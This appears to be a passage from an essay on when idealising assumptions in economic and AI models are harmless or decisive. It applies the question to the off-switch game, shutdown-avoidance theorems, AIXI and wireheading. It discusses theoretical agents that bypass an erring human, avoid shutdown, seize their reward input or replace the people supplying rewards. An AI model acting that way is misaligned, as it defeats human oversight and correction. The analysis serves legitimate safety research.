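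Hindriks argues that relaxing such assumptions is an important source of progress in economics. One of his examples concerns productivity, which economists cannot observe directly. The standard way of calculating it assumed perfect competition, and the result seemed to rise and fall with the business cycle. Robert Hall dropped that assumption and argued that the figures also reflected firms' market power. To measure this power, however, he had to assume that productivity grew at a constant rate, despite evidence against it. Progress often involves replacing one convenient assumption with another in this way, and it is still progress because economists learn from each replacement something about what the earlier result depended on.

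Allan Gibbard and Hal Varian gave another defence in 1978. They compared many economic models to caricatures, which exaggerate one feature to make it clear. If economists only wanted tractable approximations to reality, they reasoned, models should become more complex and realistic as techniques improve, but caricatures need not. Hotelling's street is a good caricature because it shows that a seller's location affects both sales and prices. But exaggeration makes a caricature poor evidence of an effect's size, so the street cannot show which of the two effects is larger.

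The defence that convenient assumptions are temporary also has a weakness, which Cherrier calls a "tractability trap". An assumption that everyone meant to drop becomes a shared convention, and new work builds on it. Paul Krugman, who defended "silly assumptions" as virtues, admitted that some have been made so often "that they come to seem natural". Cherrier also quotes the economists Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez on a well-known model in which the best tax on capital is zero. They thought this conclusion unrealistic, and said the model remained in use because there was no tractable alternative.

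### From a convenience to a claim about the world

Critics and defenders mostly have different uses of an assumption in mind. Hong and colleagues state that their guarantee needs a positive $c$, show a case where the condition fails, and test whether it holds for common biases. Kwa and colleagues state which theorems require independence and explain why real reward models probably violate it. In both papers, readers can see from the stated assumption where the result might fail. Problems arise when someone repeats the conclusion without the condition, for example by citing Hotelling as having shown that competitors grow alike.

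Using a method can also commit someone to its assumptions, even if they never state a conclusion. A developer who relies on a divergence penalty to keep reward errors harmless when training a language model assumes, knowingly or not, that those errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality. Code that infers goals with the Boltzmann formula likewise treats every mistake as a sign of low stakes.

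Better tools can remove the original reason for an assumption. The economists Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent wrote in 1979 that applied work used linear models for technical rather than theoretical reasons, given the computers of the time. The expected true value with a Cauchy error has no simple formula, but an ordinary laptop can calculate it in a fraction of a second, so convenience alone no longer justifies assuming normal errors in such a problem.

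In other cases, a faster computer is not enough. Fuller points out that only some tractability assumptions have a known correct replacement. Newton's successors knew to add the other planets, and researchers could survey shoppers to find out how the cost of a trip rises with distance. But no accepted formula describes how people turn their goals into choices, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that researchers cannot derive one from observed behaviour without further assumptions. Researchers can compare the goals they infer under several models of choice and be suspicious of any goal that appears under only one.

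## Telling a harmless idealisation from a decisive one

Hotelling's sellers are the last of seven cases in which theorists replaced an assumption and worked out the conclusion again. The table compares all seven. Three cases (the choice of prior, equal weights, and shared priors with common knowledge) have more than one row because they involve more than one conclusion.

| Assumption | Original conclusion | Changed assumption | New conclusion | Effect |
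|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing takes no time | Exact calculation beats a quick rule | Computing takes time | The quick rule wins on a slow machine | Reversed |
| A particular reference machine | Solomonoff's predictor makes a limited number of errors | A different machine | The limit may be higher but is still finite | Weakened |
| AIXI and its score use the same reference machine | AIXI gets the highest Legg-Hutter score | They use different machines | AIXI's score can be close to the lowest | Reversed |
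| The true world is among the learner's hypotheses | Its predictions converge on the correct ones | The true world is missing | It can become almost certain of a falsehood | Reversed |
| All labellings are equally likely | No learning method is better on average | Simple labellings are likelier | Methods that expect simple patterns do better | Reversed |
| All arrangements of rewards are equally likely | Most agents avoid shutdown | Training favours some arrangements | The share may be large or small | Weakened |
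| The human never errs | A robot never gains by bypassing her | She sometimes errs | A confident enough robot bypasses her | Weakened |
| Two people share a prior | If their estimates are common knowledge, they agree | Their priors differ slightly | They can disagree, but only slightly | Weakened |
| Their estimates are common knowledge | They agree | They take turns stating their estimates | They eventually agree | Kept |
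| Special conditions are common knowledge | Both players can safely choose B | They confirm by e-mails that may get lost | Both choose A | Reversed |
| Travel costs are proportional to distance | A seller gains by moving towards the middle | Costs rise with the square of distance | A seller gains by moving towards the end | Reversed |

Only one conclusion survives intact, but this doesn't show that most idealisations are decisive, because theorists have more reason to write about the assumptions that matter. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2010) mention in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* that economists can publish in even the most prestigious journals by showing that a result depends on a crucial assumption such as rationality.

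The replacements also vary in how realistic they are. People make mistakes and computers take time, but nobody has a reason to build AIXI on a dogmatic machine. That reversal therefore doesn't show how much the choice of machine matters among those a designer might pick.

### Corrections, margins and missing premises

Changing the reference machine only delays a predictor's success, but it can make an agent fail permanently, because the agent may never take the action that would correct its prior. A false belief is therefore more likely to be harmless if evidence against it arrives whatever the agent does and the agent has a hypothesis that fits that evidence. The learner with the fair coin met only the first condition, since it saw every toss but lacked the right hypothesis.

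Relaxing an idealisation slightly changes some models' conclusions very little and overturns others. In the first off-switch example, the robot keeps deferring until the human is wrong a quarter of the time. In the e-mail game, any chance of losing a message, however small, stops both players from choosing B.

A conclusion about every possible agent may fail if an idealised assumption is even slightly false, even when most single decisions would stay the same. The off-switch theorem, for example, covers robots with any degree of confidence, and however small the human's error rate, the theorem fails for some sufficiently confident robot. Conclusions that contain "always" or "never" therefore need closer checking than conclusions about one decision.

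Other theorems yield a forecast only when someone adds a premise that the proofs don't establish. The no-free-lunch theorem needs the premise that all possible worlds are equally likely. The theorems about shutdown need an estimate of which goals training produces, and theorems about AIXI need the premise that the machine in question behaves more like AIXI as its computing power grows.

### Judging a model by its predictions

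One way to avoid arguing about a model's assumptions is to judge it by its results. Friedman (1953) pointed out in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of every trader's eyes. Everyone agrees to leave eye colour out and keep the traders' costs in, because costs make more difference to what businesses do. Traders have both, so we can learn which matters only by comparing how well theories predict with and without each factor. Friedman concluded that a theory is realistic enough if its predictions are good enough for the purpose or better than those of its rivals.

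Whether an idealisation is harmless depends heavily on the model's purpose, as Friedman showed with American cigarette firms. He expected that treating the firms as perfect competitors selling an identical product would give broadly correct predictions of how a permanent rise in the cigarette tax would affect shop prices. The same assumption failed for price control in the Second World War. The firms' costs must have risen while the law capped their prices, so perfect competitors would have made fewer cigarettes, but the firms mostly kept to the legal prices and made substantially more. Friedman thought they did this because each wanted to protect its market share and the value of its brand. The assumption was therefore decisive for analysing price control but, if he was right about the tax, harmless for analysing the tax rise.

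He added that people would doubtless have recognised the problem with price control before the event. If so, they would have noticed that the model left out brands and that brands would matter here, without waiting for a prediction to fail. A defender of his criterion could reply that such knowledge comes from earlier successes and failures of prediction. It probably does, but somebody still has to examine the assumption to see whether the earlier evidence applies.

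Anyone who theorises about agents that do not exist yet is in this position. Nobody can yet compare a forecast about superintelligent agents with what such agents do, and waiting to check a forecast of disaster defeats its purpose. Theorists can test a model on existing systems, but success there may not carry over, just as success with a tax did not carry over to price control. A successful prediction may also fit several models, including much simpler ones, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment on flattery.

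Existing systems provide better evidence when they test a particular assumption instead of a whole model. The CoinRun agent was not superintelligent, but it showed that training need not select at random among the goals consistent with that training. Anyone who assumes random selection for a more capable agent has to explain why that agent's training would be different.

### When different models agree

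Robustness analysis is the obvious alternative when there is nothing to observe. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft, 2010) describes it as assessing a model's result by showing that different but related models give the same result. The biologist Richard Levins defended the method in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966) with the slogan "our truth is the intersection of independent lies".

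Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement among models is not evidence that their shared result is true. If we knew that one of the models was true, anything they all implied would also be true. But usually we know that they are all false, or do not know whether any of them is true, so their agreement may reflect something the models have in common rather than something about the world. Orzack and Sober also argued that a result shared by all the models is hard to test, because data that favour one model over another do not bear on it.

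In reply, Kuorikoski and colleagues defend the method by arguing that a model is not simply true or false as a whole. They separate three kinds of assumption. *Substantial* assumptions describe the mechanism the modeller cares about, and should be realistic. *Galilean* assumptions remove other influences, as a frictionless plane does. The rest are *tractability* assumptions. If the same mechanism gives the same result under several sets of tractability assumptions, each false in a different way, the result is less likely to come from any of those falsehoods.

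One example is the economist Paul Krugman's model of why industry clusters in one region. Firms with economies of scale want to be near a large market, and workers want to be near the firms. Krugman assumed that part of every shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg, so that he didn't have to model a transport industry. Other economists later used linear transport costs and a different formula for consumers' preferences, and the main conclusions held. In Hotelling's street model, however, changing the formula for travel costs reversed the result. Economists could tell that the transport formula was harmless in one model and decisive in the other only by rederiving the results.

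A small calculation shows how strongly such agreement supports the mechanism. Suppose a theorist thinks a result is equally likely to come from the mechanism or from the convenient assumptions. If it comes from the mechanism, every set of assumptions will yield it. If not, each set has a one in five chance of yielding it by accident. One successful derivation raises the theorist's confidence in the mechanism from 50 to 83 per cent, and a second, with independent assumptions, raises it to 96 per cent. But if the second set distorts the model in the same way as the first, it will yield the result whenever the first does, and confidence stays at 83 per cent.

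These figures measure confidence that the result follows from the mechanism, but the mechanism may not exist outside the model. If it has a 30 per cent chance of operating in the real world, the probability that it both operates and produces the result rises from 25 to 29 per cent with the second derivation. Further derivations cannot raise that probability above 30 per cent. Orzack and Sober are right that agreement between derivations cannot replace evidence about the world, and Kuorikoski and colleagues accept that robustness is worthless if the substantial assumptions have no empirical support.

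Odenbaugh and Alexandrova (2011), in *Buyer Beware*, argued that even this modest benefit is usually unattainable, because some false assumptions always remain unreplaced and modellers who draw their replacements from the same standard toolbox seldom produce independent ones. One of their examples is a theorem that different kinds of auction bring the seller the same expected revenue. It holds for a range of auctions but fails if the bidders' valuations are not independent of one another. They concluded that robustness analysis is a method of discovery, not of confirmation.

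Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, in *Robustness Analysis Disclaimer*, answered that no model ever replaces all its false assumptions, so a critic who demands this would have to reject every model. They agree that the auction theorem deserves no confidence where its false assumption matters, and they consider the dispute about "confirmation" largely terminological. For independence, they rely on other modellers, who have different skills and will try different assumptions. This helps against one person's blind spots, but not against an assumption the whole field shares.

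The theorems about shutdown contain an assumption of that kind. They cover optimal agents, retargetable agents and agents whose goals must fit their training, and in each case more of the possible goals lead away from shutdown than towards it. This agreement suggests that the result does not require optimality. A critic who objects that real agents are not perfect planners therefore has to show that a real agent's particular limits change the result, as they did for the agent that could not find all the end states.

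But all three results weight every rearrangement of the rewards equally. They are therefore not independent tests of that assumption, and their agreement is the kind Orzack and Sober warned about. By the standard of Kuorikoski and colleagues, equal weighting is a core assumption of the model and needs its own evidence, and CoinRun is evidence against it. Robustness analysis has shown researchers what to measure, as Odenbaugh and Alexandrova think it should, but it has not confirmed that trained agents will avoid shutdown.

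### Models of how an agent ought to reason

Whether a false assumption is a fault can depend on how the model is read. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz notes that the standard model of a rational agent can be read as a description of people or as an ideal they might aspire to. People who cannot factorise 82,717 in ten seconds are counterexamples to the description but not to the ideal, just as bad spelling is not a counterexample to a dictionary.

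The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives two defences of such ideals. The first is that philosophers can start by working out how an unlimited agent ought to reason, and then judge real people by how close they come, just as introductory physics leaves out friction at first. The second is that decisions can be better or worse, and the ideal shows what the best would look like. Suppose a child falls off a pier and a bystander freezes for a moment from stress. Helping at once would have been better, and we can see this by imagining someone who feels no stress, even if no such person exists.

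The comparison with physics has a weakness. Physicists treat the frictionless plane as a first step and get a better model by adding friction, but many philosophers do not expect realistic additions to improve their ideal, such as never holding inconsistent beliefs. There may also be no single best agent to imitate. The philosopher John Pollock argued that no definition of an optimal plan makes it reasonable to expect one to exist. A week with 300 decisions, each between only two options, allows about $10^{90}$ plans. Pollock recommended starting with a good enough plan and looking for small improvements.

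A more familiar objection is that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out how quickly a full check for consistency becomes infeasible. With 140 independent beliefs, there are about $1.4\times10^{42}$ combinations of true and false, and a very fast supercomputer would take 20 billion years to go through them. Against the objection, Richard Feldman and Earl Conee argued that evidence can justify a belief that a person is psychologically unable to form. For example, a mother may be unable to believe that her son committed a crime, even though all her evidence justifies believing it.

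Both sides can be right, because evaluating a belief is different from giving advice. A theorist can use the ideal to identify the belief that fits the mother's evidence without advising her on what to do next. Advice has to start from what the person can do, so a theorist who turns an ideal into advice also has to describe the person's limits accurately.

Reading a model as an ideal also excuses false assumptions only about the agent it is meant to guide. The off-switch game describes how a robot ought to choose, but the human is part of the robot's world. If she makes mistakes and the model assumes that she does not, the model is a poor guide to what the robot should do.

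### When one improvement makes things worse

The usual principle linking an ideal to real people is that they should come as close to it as they can. This principle can fail when an agent has several faults, because removing only one of them can make the agent worse off. Economists call this the problem of the *second best*.

The walker example shows how. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.35 and the walker's old umbrella fails on half of all rainy days. The outcomes have the same values as before, so leaving the umbrella at home is worth 6.5, and taking it is worth 7 × (1 − 0.35 × 0.5), or about 5.78. Now suppose the walker makes two mistakes, putting the chance of rain at only 0.25 and believing the umbrella never fails.

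| Believed chance of rain | Believed failure rate | Choice | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (wrong) | 0 (wrong) | Leave it | 6.5 |
| 0.35 (right) | 0 (wrong) | Take it | 5.78 |
| 0.25 (wrong) | 1/2 (right) | Leave it | 6.5 |
| 0.35 (right) | 1/2 (right) | Leave it | 6.5 |

The walker in the first row makes two mistakes that cancel out, and so chooses correctly. In the second row, a better weather forecast corrects one of the mistakes, and the walker makes a worse decision despite having more accurate beliefs. This lowers the walker's expected utility by about 0.72.

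The same thing happened in two earlier cases. More thorough reasoning can leave both players worse off in the e-mail game, and more information can reduce the payoff in one variant of the File Deletion Game.

The walker with no mistakes still does at least as well as any other in the table, so none of this refutes the ideal. But knowing that the perfect agent ranks first is not enough to rank the imperfect ones. To recommend a particular improvement, we have to calculate its effect on an agent that still has its other faults. Bounded optimality does this for computing power by comparing only programs that the machine can run.

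### Idealised agents as an early warning

Engineers sometimes study machines that nobody can build yet. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman used known physical law to show that the entire *Encyclopaedia Britannica* could fit on the head of a pin, though no laboratory could yet do it. Eric Drexler later called such work *exploratory engineering*. *Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) proposed studying future AI in this way. It argued that testing and formal verification apply only to specific existing systems, whereas mathematical models such as AIXI can reveal problems with whole classes of agents in advance.

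Their main example is *wireheading*. In the 1950s, rats that could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their brains pressed it repeatedly instead of eating. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proved that several kinds of AIXI-like agent would also take direct control of the input that delivers their reward. Daniel Dewey showed that an agent whose reward comes from people would try to replace them with a more reliable mechanism. In response to such results, Dewey proposed agents that learn what to value from evidence about people's preferences, and Hibbard described conditions under which an agent that values states of the world, as represented in its own model, would not wirehead.

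A warning that a design can fail needs weaker assumptions than a proof that it is safe. Such a proof may fail if any one of its assumptions is false, as the off-switch theorem does when the human makes mistakes. But one clear case of an agent maximising reward without doing its intended task is enough to show that maximising reward does not ensure that the agent does the task. Applying this warning to a real system also requires assuming that the system shares the features that cause the failure and that its limits do not prevent the failure.

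Muehlhauser and Hibbard partly address this by stating that the results do not depend on infinite computation, since they also hold for versions of AIXI that a computer could run in finite time. But a finite time can be far longer than any real machine has, so Wang's question of whether agents with scarce resources behave the same way remains open for these results.

The analogy with Feynman is also imperfect, because the laws of physics apply to every device anyone will ever build, while a theorem about AIXI-like agents applies only to agents that meet its conditions. Muehlhauser and Hibbard acknowledge that they are stretching Drexler's idea and that their models may not lead to useful designs. Idealised models can also leave out dangers that come from an agent's limits. For example, a model in which the agent never runs short of time leaves out what happens when a machine skips a safety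 check to save time.

### Several models instead of one

The most common model of a future AI is an agent that maximises expected utility. One argument for it starts with someone who prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. Starting with an apple, this person will pay a penny for each of three trades and end up with the same apple and 3 pence less. Theorems show that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms, one of which rules out such cycles, behaves as if maximising expected utility. According to the argument, violating any axiom exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss, and a highly capable AI would avoid such losses, so it would behave like the model.

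Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, finds a fault at each stage. Nobody has found a series of trades that guarantees a loss for an agent that violates continuity, one of the axioms. The closest case is an agent that would pay a penny to avoid some terrible outcome, however small its probability, which may be unwise but is not a sure loss.

A capable agent may also have more useful things to do than make itself immune to every such trap. Company boards that vote by majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X even if no director does, yet many successful companies have such boards. A trap does no harm unless somebody has the knowledge and the means to set it. Bales suggests that developers might do better to improve, for instance, the system's understanding of financial markets, where others could exploit it in more ordinary ways.

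Bales's last objection is that the conclusion can't be used to predict behaviour without some knowledge of the agent's utilities. The fruit trader may value an apple at the end of the afternoon more than a carrot in the middle of it. If utilities can depend on times and actions in this way, any behaviour maximises some utility function. This theorem too needs an extra premise, and Bales thinks researchers might find one by studying present training methods or by arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals. He expects the pressure to avoid losses to push AI systems some way towards the model, though perhaps not very close to it.

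Bales therefore recommends using several models, including expected utility theory, game theory, looser ideas of what it means to pursue a goal, and predictive processing from cognitive science. He compares such models to "small islands of evidence in a vast sea of uncertainty". His proposal assumes that each model is informative about the question, and the models' agreement is stronger evidence if they go wrong in different ways. This is the same independence that caused trouble for robustness analysis. Standard game theory already assumes that its players maximise expected utility, so its agreement with expected utility theory adds little.

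One model is enough to raise a possibility, but a forecast needs more, so early warning is compatible with the use of several models. For example, AIXI-like models imply that a capable agent will wirehead, meaning that it will seize control of its reward. Turner holds that training with rewards need not make an agent seek reward. These views differ on what training produces, which researchers can investigate in existing systems by giving a trained agent an easy way to obtain the reward without doing the task.
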